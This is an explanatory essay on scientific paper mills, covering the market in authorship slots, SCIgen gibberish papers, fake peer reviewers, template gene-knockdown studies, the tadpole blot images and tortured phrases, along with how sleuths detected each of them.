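# Paper mills as a precedent for research output optimized for acceptance

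## What a paper mill sells, and what journals check

A paper mill is a business that produces poor or fabricated scientific papers, sells places in their author lists and arranges for journals to publish them. Its customers are mostly researchers and doctors whose careers depend on publications. Reporters for *Science* described the trade in China in 2013, and investigators have since traced thousands of published papers to mills there and in Iran and Russia. Mills work towards acceptance, a journal or conference's decision to publish a paper, usually after review by other specialists. They earn the same whether or not the paper reports any research. Some developers of automated research systems, which are AI systems that carry out most steps of a study from idea to written paper, now also judge their systems by acceptance. Mills have been working towards it for twenty years longer.

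Definitions of a paper mill vary. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors and publishers, defined mills in *Systematic manipulation of the publishing process via 'paper mills'* (2020) as “profit oriented, unofficial and potentially illegal organisations” that make and sell fraudulent manuscripts resembling real research. COPE added that mills may also handle submission and sell authorship once a journal has accepted the article. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) defined them as “sellers of mass-produced low quality and fabricated research”. This definition is broader because it includes poor research that isn't fraudulent, and some mills do sell authorship on real but weak studies. Richardson and colleagues also acknowledge that the term is still nebulous, and that some of the coordinated fraud they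 found may come from informal groups of academics who charge nothing.

Paper mills usually sell authorship slots, which are places in a paper's author list that anyone can buy, whatever they contributed. A mill may deal with journals itself or use a broker to get its papers accepted, sometimes through editors who cooperate. Brokers are naturally interested in special issues, themed collections within a journal that are often run by an outside guest editor. Hindawi used guest editors this way on a large scale before its mass retractions.

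### From submission to decision

Most journals handle submissions in much the same way. One author uploads the manuscript, names the co-authors and, at many journals, can suggest reviewers. Staff check the format and run the text through plagiarism software. An editor, typically a working academic with other duties, then reads the paper and either rejects it at once or invites two or three specialists to review it. The reviewers, who are normally unpaid, send back written reports with a recommendation. The editor weighs the reports and accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. A revised version may go back to the same reviewers.

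Reviewers advise the editor, who decides whether to accept a paper, so whoever controls the editor does not need to convince the reviewers. At *PLOS ONE*, a very large general journal, editors are supposed to be assigned at random, but Richardson and Hong's team point out that editors are hard to recruit and that authors may recommend one. An author therefore has a fair chance of getting the editor they want.

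Mills promise acceptance before the referee reports are in, which an honest journal cannot do. Elsevier, one of the largest publishers, told Research Professional News that it knew of mills claiming to guarantee acceptance in its journals.

Acceptance does not guarantee that a paper will count toward a career. Most employers who count papers check whether a database such as Scopus or Web of Science lists the journal. The companies that run these databases choose which journals to include, and they can later drop one, which is called deindexing. Its papers then often stop counting for careers. The journal itself can also issue a retraction, a notice that readers should no longer rely on a particular paper. Retractions come late. According to infoDOCKET's *Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) and STM Publish Research Report* (2022), which summarizes a 2022 study by COPE and the publishers'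 association STM, readers usually raise concerns first, then an investigation follows that can take some time, and only then does the journal retract the paper.

### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer with the manuscript, a few hours and knowledge of the field can judge whether the question is new, whether the method could answer it, whether the statistics suit the design and whether the conclusions go beyond the results. A careful reader can also notice that a table doesn't match the text, or that a reference has nothing to do with the sentence that cites it.

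All of this assumes that the authors did what they describe. Reviewers do not visit the laboratory, and they rarely work through the raw data, the original measurements behind the tables and figures. In 2020 COPE called asking for those data “a logical first step”, but noted that the files may need specialist software and that invented data can look ordinary when an editor examines one paper at a time. COPE's later guidance lets editors decide whether to request primary data.

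Comparing papers with one another works better. A mill that reuses a stock image doesn't need to doctor it, so the image shows no trace of manipulation, and the mill can even supply data to go with it. The reuse becomes visible when the same image appears in another paper, quite possibly from another publisher. Phil Hurst of the Royal Society wrote in a comment on COPE's discussion page that one of the society's journals had retracted two papers from a group of eight with identical figures and tables. A reviewer who saw only one of the eight had nothing to compare it with.

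Plagiarism checks can also miss translated articles. In the same comments, Anna Abalkina, who studies academic fraud, described mills that translated published Russian articles into English and submitted them to international journals as new work. She and her co-authors had found 259 such papers, with more than 1,000 researchers listed as authors. She wrote that an editor was very unlikely to notice.

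Authorship sales are even harder to detect because they leave no mark on the paper. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology, has compiled nearly 15,000 retraction records from computer science. Fewer than 2 percent cite violations directly related to authorship, while about seven in ten cite problems with peer review, as he explained in ERR's *Effect of research paper mills enough to start affecting LLM query results*. Sokolov does not conclude that authorship sales are rare. Publishers list the violations they could prove in a retraction notice, and buyers and sellers arrange authorship slots privately.

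### Acceptance as a proxy

Universities, hospitals and funders want the people they pay to contribute to knowledge. Contributions are hard to measure, so they count accepted papers as a proxy. This is reasonable because most researchers' surest way to get a paper accepted is to do decent work. As long as that holds, a longer list of papers is some evidence of a larger contribution. The inference fails for anyone who has an easier way to get papers accepted than doing the work.

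This problem is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. Suppose a hospital notices that its best doctors tend to publish, and so requires two papers for promotion. Before the rule, only curious doctors bothered to publish, so a paper was evidence about the doctor who wrote it. After the rule, every candidate has two papers, including those with no time or talent for research, so the hospital can no longer use the number to tell candidates apart. Richardson and Hong's team think something similar has happened across science, where citation scores, journal impact factors and university rankings began as rough indicators and soon became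 targets.

Such rules give buyers their motive. A COPE press release (2020) described them as people who must publish research to get a job or a promotion. Some institutions credit only articles in indexed journals. In China, many doctors and nurses have needed papers for promotion, although research is a minor part of their work. *Knowledge, attitudes and practices about research misconduct among medical residents* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 6,200 residents at 17 large hospitals in southwest China between November 2022 and March 2023. According to the 2025 article by Richardson and Hong's team, 46.7 percent of respondents reported buying and selling papers, letting other people write papers for them or writing papers for others. The share who had bought a paper must be smaller, perhaps much smaller, because that figure combines several kinds of conduct. But the questionnaire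 reached residents through the heads of teaching management at their own hospitals, which would not have encouraged them to admit misconduct. Penalties do little to deter buyers. In Times Higher Education's *Price of a scientific article?*, Reese Richardson called the consequences of taking part “very light and very infrequent” for both individuals and institutions.

### The market in authorship slots

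Until recently, outsiders knew about prices only from scattered anecdotes. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collects 18,710 text advertisements from seven businesses, which operate from India, Iraq, Uzbekistan, Latvia, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Three advertise on the messaging app Telegram and four on their own websites. The advertisements date from March 2020 to April 2026, and 15,839 state a price. The median asking price for a first-author slot on an article, the most sought-after place in many fields, is 788 US dollars.

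| Author position | Positions with a price | Median (US dollars) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,206 | 788 | 57 | 5,631 |
| Second | 4,376 | 676 | 54 | 5,068 |
| Third | 4,397 | 570 | 48 | 4,505 |
| Fourth | 2,995 | 560 | 42 | 3,379 |
| Fifth | 1,618 | 420 | 36 | 1,800 |

Prices differ widely between countries, probably because sellers charge what local academics can pay. The compilers chose channels and sites that were easy to collect, ignored advertisements posted as images, and recorded asking prices, which may differ from what buyers paid. They also had to discard thousands of fake listings that one firm had planted. The medians are therefore a shaky guide to the world market, though they are the first central estimates available.

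Almost two in three of the advertisements mention Scopus, and more than a quarter mention Web of Science. Four of the seven businesses never name the journal. They give its index and approximate rank instead, such as “Scopus Q1”, which means the top quarter of journals in a field by citations, so customers know how the paper will count before they know where it will appear. The Indian business, which also sells places on textbooks and patents, advertised “100% Scopus Paper Indexation Guaranteed” for a batch of conference papers, with acceptance in 45 to 60 days and six authors per paper.

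Richardson and colleagues do not name the seven firms, but the Russian one is almost certainly International Publisher, since they cite Abalkina's 2023 study of that company for background on it. International Publisher is based in Moscow, and its website dates from 2018. Between 2019 and 2021 it asked from 180 to 5,000 euros for an authorship slot, depending on the prestige of the journal and the position in the list. It offered slots on many papers before they were written, and found writers once enough customers had signed up. It also approached researchers who had written legitimate articles and offered to sell slots on those, so a legitimate paper can list false authors. Abalkina matched 419 published articles to the firm's offers. Nearly 100 of them had appeared in a single journal on learning technology, apparently with help from editors who ran special issues. In 2019 the company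 behind Web of Science sent International Publisher a cease-and-desist letter, which the firm ignored.

In one contract in the BuyTheBy collection, the Russian firm sold a customer third place in the author list of an article about boron nitride nanosheets for 41,000 rubles, somewhat over 500 dollars at the time. The firm guaranteed that Scopus and Web of Science would index the article. Under the contract, the service was complete once the customer received the journal's official confirmation of acceptance, so the editor's decision was the only test of delivery.

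Reporters at Estonia's public broadcaster ERR invented a computer scientist called John Robert Steezy, collected the contact details of seven active sellers from Facebook groups and, posing as Steezy, asked each seller over WhatsApp about buying a place on a paper (Peetsalu, *Experiment*, 6 September 2026). Five replied within half an hour. More than twenty offers came in over the same period, according to Il Foglio's *The market for scientific authorship. What are ‘paper mills’?* (2026). The most expensive offer was 800 dollars, for an article that the seller said would be published within 20 days, though legitimate review and editing can take months. The cheapest, at 200 dollars, would have made the computer scientist a co-author of a paper in a fisheries journal.

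The Estonian version, ERR Novaator's *Eksperiment*, describes the sample articles in more detail. Apart from a couple of odd offers, they looked like real scientific texts, and only closer reading turned up illogical figures and arbitrary references. One salesman explained the process by phone in fluent English and wanted payment only after the journal had approved the text. Within a few hours, every conversation was one email away from sending off a paper under Steezy's name. The reporters stopped there to avoid adding another fake to the literature. Because they bought nothing, they didn't test the seller's promise of 20 days, but the experiment does show how little effort or inside knowledge a buyer needs. Lauri Laanisto, a scientist at the Estonian University of Life Sciences, found by chance that a study he had worked on was for sale in slightly altered form.

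### What one paper might bring in

At the median prices of 788, 676, 570, 560 and 420 dollars, a paper that sold its first five slots would bring in about 3,014 dollars. This is a rough figure, because each median comes from a different set of papers, far fewer listings have a fifth slot than a first, and some papers are published with slots unfilled. Totals also vary between advertisements in the collection. The Uzbek business offered the first four slots on a study of metal laminates for 1,600, 1,500, 1,400 and 1,200 dollars, or 5,700 in all. The Iraqi business asked for a total of 1,850 dollars for the four open slots on a paper about solar storage, on which a fifth was already taken.

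In 2024, a reporter for *Science* uncovered a mill's offer to pay an editor 3,000 dollars for each of its papers that the editor accepted. A mill that took in only the sum above would have 14 dollars left after the bribe, before paying a writer. The two figures come from different businesses, so the comparison is only an illustration and doesn't show any firm's profit. Still, a mill that makes such an offer must take in well over 3,000 dollars a paper, or expect to. Richardson and colleagues infer that this mill's author slots cost roughly 3,000 dollars each, nearly four times the median for a first author.

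Other reported offers are in the same range or above it. Csaba Szabo, a pharmacologist at the University of Fribourg, wrote in *Operation “Publishable Garbage”* (2025) that a Chinese mill offered him 1,500 to 5,000 dollars a paper to ghost-write or to get its manuscripts into a journal he edited. The mill would pay him once the journal accepted the paper. George Washington University's *Paper Mills Are Bribing Journal Editors as Retractions Soar*, a summary of the *Science* investigation, mentions payments of up to 20,000 dollars and a list of more than 50 editors who had signed on with one Chinese mill.

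On those terms Szabo would have earned nothing from a paper that the journal rejected, so he bore the risk. The salesman who spoke to the Estonian reporters let buyers pay after acceptance, which puts the risk on the mill. A mill can reduce that risk by writing more convincing papers, but a convincing paper may still meet a hostile reviewer. Paying the editor can protect the paper from hostile reviewers as well.

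## Generated nonsense, faked reviewers and template papers, 2005-2020

Authors had cheaper ways to get papers accepted than bribing an editor, and used them long before anyone reported an offer of 3,000 dollars. From 2005 onwards, some submitted computer-generated nonsense to conferences that barely reviewed it. Others reviewed their own manuscripts under false names. In biomedicine, near-copies of a single kind of cancer study got past reviewers, who each saw only one copy and had no reason to doubt it. Not all of this was the work of paper mills. Three students wrote the nonsense generator as a joke, and the researchers in the two best-known cases of faked review were helping themselves and their friends.

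### SCIgen

In 2005 Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, computer science graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), were tired of emails from conferences asking for papers, so they wrote SCIgen, a program that generates random computer-science papers with graphs, figures and citations. They wrote on its home page, MIT's *SCIgen*, that their aim was “to maximize amusement, rather than coherence”. They also suggested a practical use for the program, submitting its papers to conferences with suspiciously low standards.

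They tried this on the World Multi-Conference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics, which was due to meet in Orlando that July. According to MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade* (2005), the organizers accepted one paper, "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy", and rejected another that was equally meaningless. The organizers withdrew the invitation after the students described the prank online. By then the students had raised enough in donations to travel to Orlando anyway, where they held their own session in the conference hotel and gave three randomly generated talks.

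The organizers had accepted “Rooter” as a non-reviewed paper, so the prank showed that this conference would take a paper nobody had assessed, but not that a reviewer could mistake nonsense for research.

SCIgen works from a context-free grammar, which is a list of rules for replacing placeholders with text. The replacement text can contain more placeholders, and the program keeps replacing them until only words are left. Labbé, Labbé and Portet, in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, illustrate this with a tiny grammar that imitates a famous Churchill speech. Its basic sentence is “We shall [verb] in the [place]”, with six possible verbs and six possible places. The program picks this short form one time in four, and each verb and each place one time in six, so the chance of getting “We shall dance in the air” is 1/4 × 1/6 × 1/6, or one in 144. Other rules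 make longer sentences by adding a comma and another clause of the same kind.

SCIgen does the same with much longer lists and with computing jargon. One of its templates for an opening sentence begins “Many [people] would agree that, had it not been for [noun]”. In the abstract of “Rooter” this became “Many physicists would agree that, had it not been for congestion control”, and the sentence went on to credit congestion control with the evaluation of web browsers. The grammar is sound because the students wrote the sentence frames by hand and the program only fills the gaps. Other rules arrange the sentences into a title, an abstract, an introduction, related work, a model, an evaluation and a bibliography. Someone who skims the result finds the usual headings, correct English and familiar terms. The program grew out of a generator of high-school essays at SparkNotes, an online study guide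 Krohn had co-founded, according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled scientific journals*.

### Finding SCIgen papers by their vocabulary

Anyone could download SCIgen for free. In April 2010, Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist at Joseph Fourier University in Grenoble, used it to write 102 papers by an invented researcher named Ike Antkare, and got Google Scholar to list them. According to Nature's *Publishers withdraw more than 120 gibberish papers* (2014), this gave Antkare an h-index of 94 (94 papers with at least 94 citations each) and made him the 21st most highly cited scientist in the world.

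Google Scholar gathers papers from the open web, so fake papers could easily get into it. Publishers' subscription databases were supposed to be safer, because customers paid for them and somebody had selected the contents. Cyril Labbé and his colleague Dominique Labbé tested that assumption in *Duplicate and fake publications in the scientific literature* (2013), using vocabulary to recognize SCIgen papers without reading them.

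Their method measures the distance between two texts. For texts of equal length, it counts how often each word occurs in each text, adds up the differences and divides the sum by the total number of words in both. For example, “we shall dance tonight” and “we shall fight tonight” differ by one in their counts of “dance” and by one in their counts of “fight”, so the distance is 2 divided by 8, or 0.25, which means that a quarter of the words in one text are missing from the other. Texts that use the same words equally often have a distance of 0, and texts with no words in common have a distance of 1. If one text is longer, the method scales its counts down first. A clustering program then joins the two closest texts, then the next closest, and so on until it has grouped the whole collection.

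Labbé and colleagues later tried this on a dozen SCIgen papers and a dozen papers by human computer scientists. The average distance between the two groups was 0.62, clearly more than is usual between people writing in the same genre at the same time. The SCIgen papers all formed one cluster. Simpler measurements also separated the two groups.

| Measurement | SCIgen papers | Human computer-science papers |
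|---|---|---|
| Different words in a 10,000-word stretch | 1,539 | 2,178 |
| Average sentence length, in words | 13.7 | 17.3 |
| Sentence length above which half the text falls, in words | 16.7 | 23.1 |

SCIgen uses about three different words for every four that a human computer scientist uses. Its sentences are also too short and too similar. Both faults arise because the program can only reshuffle phrases that the students typed in. Labbé and colleagues describe it as behaving like a single author who always writes about the same subject. The test used only a few dozen texts, but the gap is so wide that a larger sample would be unlikely to close it.

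The method looks only at which words a text contains, not what they mean. Labbé and colleagues showed this with a Markov chain, a generator that picks each word according to what tends to follow the previous words in a set of real texts, in this case Barack Obama's State of the Union addresses. Its output was obvious gibberish, often ungrammatical, but it used Obama's words about as often as he did, and the clustering program grouped it with the real speeches. SCIgen's papers, by contrast, were easy for software to pick out, but an inattentive human reader might miss them.

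### The withdrawals and the papers that stayed

By early 2014 Labbé had catalogued SCIgen papers in more than 30 conference proceedings from 2008 to 2013. The German publisher Springer had published 16 of them, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had published more than 100. Labbé had told the IEEE about 85 papers in 2012 and a second batch in December 2013, and it removed both. According to Nature, the web pages for the second batch gave no explanation. Springer confirmed that its proceedings had been peer reviewed. These papers are stronger evidence against reviewing than “Rooter” was, although nobody outside the conferences knows whether the papers had reviewers or what those reviewers did.

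Who submitted the papers, and why, remained unclear. Most of the conferences took place in China, and most of the named authors had Chinese affiliations. Labbé wrote to many of them and got few replies. One author said he had submitted his paper to test the conference. Another was listed on an e-commerce paper whose abstract described an effort to disprove that spreadsheets “can be made knowledge-based, empathic, and compact”. He told *Nature* that he first heard of the paper when the conference organizers notified his university, and that he did not know why his name was on it.

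Springer paid for a doctoral project on detecting SCIgen papers and released the resulting software, SciDetect, to the public in 2015. By then, checking a manuscript for SCIgen text took almost no effort. According to *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (Cabanac, 2022), the preprint server arXiv, which screens submissions by computer, seems to have let in only one SCIgen paper. Conferences with reviewers and programme committees had let in many more.

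Labbé knew in 2014 that he might have missed some papers, because he could not download everything in the subscription databases. A few years later he and Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, got round this by searching the literature for phrases from SCIgen's grammar, such as “though many skeptics said it couldn't be done” (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022, *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*). A full-text search engine can find such phrases without anyone having to download the papers.

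Cabanac and Labbé (2021), in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. Their detector had a precision of 83.6 percent, so about one in six flagged papers was a false alarm. Publishers had formally retracted 12 of the 243 and quietly removed another 34. They were still distributing the other 197 without warning, some of them for money. Quiet removal is a poor remedy because people who have already downloaded or cited the paper don't learn that it was nonsense.

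The three most affected publishers, none of which made news in 2014, had published 150 of the 243 papers. Trans Tech Publications in Switzerland had published 57, Blue Eyes Intelligence Engineering and Sciences Publication in India 54, and Atlantis Press in France 39, according to St. Cloud State University's *publish or perish* (2021), a blog post with extracts from *Nature*'s coverage. IOP Publishing, which belongs to Britain's Institute of Physics, withdrew five more computer-generated papers in 2021 on Labbé's advice, according to *Publisher retracting five papers because of clear evidence that they were computer-generated* (2021) on Retraction Watch, a blog that records retractions. The count has kept rising as the searches continue, to more than 280 according to The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener*.

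SCIgen papers are rare, at about 75 per million papers in information and computing sciences by Cabanac and Labbé's estimate. They matter more for the motive that some of them reveal. In these papers, someone had edited the bibliography to cite genuine papers. Databases count such citations like any others, so the edits can raise a chosen researcher's citation score. For that purpose, the text only has to fill pages and doesn't have to be convincing.

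### Authors who reviewed themselves

A paper in weak conference proceedings does little for a career in fields where employers want journal articles. Journals are harder to get into, but between 2012 and 2015 editors learned how easily authors could abuse the option to suggest their own reviewers.

Ferguson, Marcus and Oransky (2014) described the method in a feature for *Nature*. Their opening case was Hyung-In Moon, who studied medicinal plants at Dongguk University in South Korea. When a journal asked him to suggest reviewers, he supplied names, some of real scientists and some invented, with email addresses that often led to him or his colleagues. When the editor wrote to one of these addresses, Moon or a colleague answered as the reviewer, so the journal received a report from someone who wanted the paper accepted.

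According to BioSpace's *Publishing*, which reprinted the start of the feature, the reports were mostly favourable and suggested some improvements to the papers, as real reports do. Claudiu Supuran, editor-in-chief of *The Journal of Enzyme Inhibition and Medicinal Chemistry*, became suspicious because the reports arrived so fast, often within 24 hours, when editors usually have to beg busy people to review a paper. Moon later admitted that he had invented the email addresses.

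Peter Chen, a researcher at National Pingtung University of Education in Taiwan, did the same on a much larger scale. In 2013 Ali Nayfeh, then editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Vibration and Control*, and its publisher SAGE learned of a possible ring of reviewers with assumed or fabricated identities. According to a news release reproduced in infoDOCKET's *Academic Journals* (2014), SAGE investigated for 14 months and in July 2014 retracted 60 articles, which had appeared over four years. Physics Today's *Peer-review fraud cited in retraction of 60 academic papers* (2014) reports that the ring may have used as many as 130 email accounts, and that Chen reviewed at least one of his own papers under an alias. SAGE called it a "peer review and citation ring", so the members apparently cited one another as well as giving one another good reviews.

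Both men used a weakness in ScholarOne, a submission system that many journals use. ScholarOne emailed each invited reviewer a link with login details, and anyone who opened the email could sign in as the reviewer without a further identity check. In an article carried by Scientific American, a vice-president at Thomson Reuters, which owned ScholarOne, told the reporters that journals and their editors were responsible for inviting properly qualified reviewers.

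The website Epistemio also objected to blaming the software. Its *Confusing Nature article on peer-review scams* (2014) complained that the feature hid the real flaws in the review process behind talk of vulnerabilities in publishing software. This is mostly right. A more secure login would not have stopped Moon, because the editor had taken the reviewer's address from him and would have sent the new password there. An editor who looked up the supposed reviewer on a university website and wrote to the address there would have reached the real scientist, or found that no such person existed. Software did make it easier to skip that step, because an editor could pick a suggested name from a form and let the system send the invitation without learning anything about the person.

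Publishers found more fake reviewers once they knew what to look for. In November 2014 BioMed Central, an open-access publisher in the Springer group, found about 50 manuscripts whose authors had recommended fake reviewers. It had already published five of them, according to Retraction Watch's *The Peer Review Scam*. BioMed Central later retracted 43 articles because of fake reviews, and Springer retracted another 64 in August 2015. Retraction Watch's *17 retractions from SAGE journals* put the worldwide total of such retractions at 250.

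Moon and Chen worked for themselves and people they knew. In the later cases, agencies that authors paid for help with their papers probably supplied many of the invented reviewers. Setting up 130 convincing accounts would hardly be worth the time for an author who needs one paper, but an agency can reuse them for many customers. Reuse is also risky, because an editor who exposes one account can look up every other paper it reviewed. A faked review does not show that the paper itself was fabricated. Some of the retracted articles may have reported real experiments whose authors did not want to risk an independent review.

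### One study with the gene changed

Paper mills can't always choose who reviews a paper, so they also need manuscripts that pass real reviewers. In cancer research, they seem to have found gene-knockdown studies suitable for this.

A knockdown experiment tests what a gene does by nearly switching it off. Researchers add a short piece of RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the rest of the cell. Its sequence of about twenty letters matches part of the gene, and the cell responds by destroying that gene's instructions. The researchers then compare these cells with cells given a control sequence, which should match no human gene. If cancer cells grow more slowly after the knockdown, they conclude that the gene helps the cancer grow and may be a target for treatment.

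This design is easy to copy because the experiments, the order of the figures and most of the sentences can stay the same while the gene and the cancer change. Cabanac describes the pattern as the effect of gene X on organ or condition Y. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and pairing them with 20 common cancers gives 400,000 possible titles. Nearly all of those studies would be new, because nobody has tested most genes in most cancers.

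A reviewer who receives one such paper has little to object to. The question is new, the method is standard, and the result is believable because many genes affect how fast cells grow. The reasons for choosing the gene may be thin, but that is common in honest papers too. Reviewers judge originality by checking whether anyone has already published the same finding, and nobody has published on this gene in this cancer. They have no reason to look for nearly identical papers about other genes.

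In 2014, Jennifer Byrne, a professor of molecular oncology at the University of Sydney, noticed that some gene knockdown papers contained wrong sequences. Researchers have to print the sequences they used in these experiments, so a reader can check them without relying on judgement. The check takes a few minutes with BLAST, a free search tool from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information that finds where a sequence occurs in known genomes. It shows whether a sequence meant to silence a gene matches that gene, and whether a control sequence matches nothing. According to Cabanac, Byrne went on to find hundreds of false claims this way.

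In 2017 Byrne and Cyril Labbé, who had turned from SCIgen to biomedical papers, described 48 very similar knockdown studies. *Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications* (Labbé, Grima and colleagues, 2019) introduced a tool for checking such papers and reported that 38 of the 48 gave a wrong identity for at least one sequence. In some cases, different authors had used the same sequence to silence a gene and as a control that should do nothing, and both had reported the effect they hoped for, so at least one of the experiments cannot have happened as described.

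A wrong sequence can be an honest error, since researchers copy sequences by hand and suppliers make mistakes. Biologists had already found wrong sequences on commercial gene chips in the early 2000s. But honest error is a poor explanation when the same wrong sequence appears in papers about different genes. There are about a trillion possible strings of twenty DNA letters, so separate laboratories would practically never make the same mistake independently. If they had all copied the sequence from one earlier paper, they should also have copied the name of the gene. A simpler explanation is that the papers share a manuscript template, and whoever filled in the new gene forgot to change the sequence. *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* (2022), by Park and colleagues, including Byrne and Labbé, lists other features that these papers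 share: unusually similar wording, the same arrangement of figures, generic experiments and superficial reasons for studying the gene. Cabanac adds that some authors named a supplier, "Hollybio", that nobody could trace.

Byrne's group proposed that paper mills could be behind the papers, but has been careful to call this a hypothesis. Nobody had an invoice or advertisement for any of the 48, whereas Abalkina later had such evidence for papers from International Publisher. The hypothesis would explain why groups with no apparent connection shared both wording and mistakes.

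Labbé, Byrne and their colleagues called the tool Seek & Blastn. It extracts the sequences from a paper together with what the authors say about them, runs each one through BLAST and flags the mismatches. A person then checks the flagged sequences, because the software can misread a table or a gene name. The group used it to check about 13,700 sequences in about 3,400 papers and found errors in 712 of the papers, or 21 percent. The researchers had chosen which journals and topics to screen, so this is not an estimate for gene research in general. Some of the errors must be honest mistakes, but they are still a problem for anyone who wants to repeat the experiment, because a wrong sequence silences the wrong gene whether or not it is fraudulent.

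Other researchers had cited the 712 papers about 17,000 times, an average of about 24 each. Cabanac suspects that some of the authors manipulated citations on a large scale. But scientists acting in good faith could account for much of that total, since someone who looks up a gene and finds a paper saying it drives lung cancer has reason to cite it. Citation counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

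Publishers reacted slowly. By 2019, two years after Byrne and Labbé described the 48 papers, journals had retracted 14 of them. Counting other papers the researchers had reported, there were 17 retractions, 5 expressions of concern, which warn readers while a question is open, and 4 corrections. Cabanac writes that publishers such as Springer and the IEEE took a few months to retract the SCIgen papers in his and Labbé's count, and much longer to deal with papers that were not complete nonsense. An editor can recognize a SCIgen paper from one paragraph, but for a knockdown paper the editor has to write to the authors, who may answer that they made a typing error and send a corrected sequence, and then decide whether to believe them.

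### The tadpole papers

Knockdown papers also need pictures, usually western blots, to show that the gene is off. A western blot separates the proteins in a sample by size and shows each one as a dark band. If the band for the gene's protein fades after the knockdown, the experiment has worked. Real blots are untidy, with bands that smear or lean and scratches and stains in the background.

In 2018 Jana Christopher, who checks images for the scientific publisher FEBS Press, warned that unrelated groups of authors were submitting blots with the same background. In February 2020 Elisabeth Bik, a Dutch microbiologist who had left her job to look for faulty images in published papers, described a much larger set on her blog. Bik is probably the best known of the sleuths, who look for fraud in published papers, usually unpaid and independently of the publishers. She and several others, most of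 them using pseudonyms, had collected more than 400 papers by different authors, mostly at Chinese hospitals, with similar-looking blots. The bands were smooth and evenly spaced, without smears or stains, and many had a thick end and a thin tail. Bik called the presumed source the Tadpole Paper Mill.

The papers' titles and bar chart layouts also followed patterns. Most likely, someone pasted or generated blot bands on a stock background and changed the labels to suit each manuscript. To a reviewer with only one of the papers, the blots would have looked unusually clean, which normally counts in a paper's favour.

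Bik's list was one of several that appeared that year. In March 2021 Else and Van Noorden reported in *The fight against fake-paper factories that churn out sham science*, published in *Nature*, that journals had retracted at least 370 papers publicly linked to paper mills since January 2020. The sleuths' lists named more than 1,000, so well over half of the listed papers had not been retracted. The tally covers only papers that someone had publicly named, so it gives little indication of how many more there were. The sleuths could also have been wrong about some of them, since resemblance between papers is better evidence of a common source than of who was paid.

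The sleuths found most of the papers by looking for features that unrelated authors should not share, as Labbé had done with SCIgen's vocabulary and Byrne with the wrong sequences. Mills have trouble avoiding such evidence because they save money by reusing text, images and sequences, and each reuse gives sleuths another paper to compare. But the comparison usually comes too late to stop the first copies. Most of the tadpole papers, for example, did not exist yet when journals received the earliest ones.

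## Tortured phrases as evidence of disguised copying, from 2021

Copying a published paper takes less work than building a template, but plagiarism software makes it risky. By 2018 some authors and mills were using websites that replace words with synonyms to get past the software. The websites also replaced technical terms, which have no synonyms, with garbled substitutes known as tortured phrases, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Sleuths have searched for these phrases since 2021 and found them in tens of thousands of papers.

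### From random forest to arbitrary timberland

Plagiarism software looks for strings of words that two texts share. Suppose a published paper contains the sentence "We trained a random forest on big data to reduce the mean square error", and a new manuscript repeats it. If the software compares runs of five words, all ten runs in this sentence match. A page of such sentences would give an editor good reason to reject the manuscript.

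The copier therefore pastes the sentence into a paraphrasing tool, also called a text spinner, which replaces words with synonyms from a thesaurus. The tool might return "We prepared an arbitrary timberland on huge information to lessen the mean square blunder". The longest string the two sentences share is "the mean square", which is too short for the software to report.

The sentence is still grammatical, and a reader who knows no computing might only find it clumsy. A specialist would see at once that something was wrong, because a random forest is a standard machine-learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees, and anyone who uses it knows its name. The sentence is invented, but sleuths have found all three of its tortured phrases in published papers.

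Spinners also garble ordinary words. Retraction Watch's *Plague of anomalies in conference proceedings hint at systemic issues* (2023) quotes a 2021 conference abstract that calls lung disease "the most every now and again observed sort of Tumor growth". The original probably said "most frequently observed".

### Microprocessors and Microsystems

Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov introduced the term in *Tortured phrases* (2021). Cabanac and Labbé were computer scientists who had been hunting for SCIgen papers, and Alexander Magazinov, a sleuth who then worked at the Russian technology company Yandex, had joined them. They found the first phrases by chance, searched for other papers containing them, collected new phrases from those papers, and worked out which term each phrase had replaced. On 25 May 2021 they entered 30 phrases into Dimensions, a search engine that covers the full text of papers.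 *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier journal, had the most matches. Scopus and Web of Science both listed it, so its papers counted towards researchers' careers.

They then looked at how long the journal took to accept papers. The median was 161 days for the volumes of 2018 to 2020 and 25 days for those of early 2021. Meanwhile, output nearly tripled, from 174 papers in early 2020 to 499 a year later. Many papers also had almost identical dates. In one group of 30, all authors submitted on 22 or 23 November 2020, sent revisions on 9 or 10 December and received acceptances on 14 or 15 December. Special issues contained 340 of the 389 papers from early 2021 that the journal accepted in under 30 days. Cabanac and colleagues could not explain these patterns by any normal editorial process.

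They also found that 394 of the 404 papers accepted in under 30 days had authors in mainland China, compared with 58 of the 615 that took more than 40 days. They thought the journal might be treating Chinese papers differently. But most of the fast papers were in a few special issues, so the difference may instead reflect where the contributors to those issues were based.

Some papers contained passages that are better evidence of copying than a tortured phrase alone, because a reader can compare them with the source. An article on nursing after heart valve surgery contained a mangled description of a water-leak detector, taken from an electronics website together with its diagram. An article on logistics contained spun abstracts of papers it cited. One abstract, about classifying Turkish tweets, kept the original accuracy rates of 89.97, 84.02, 73.86 and 63.68 percent. In another, the abbreviation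 CNN, for convolutional neural network, had become "Cable News Network".

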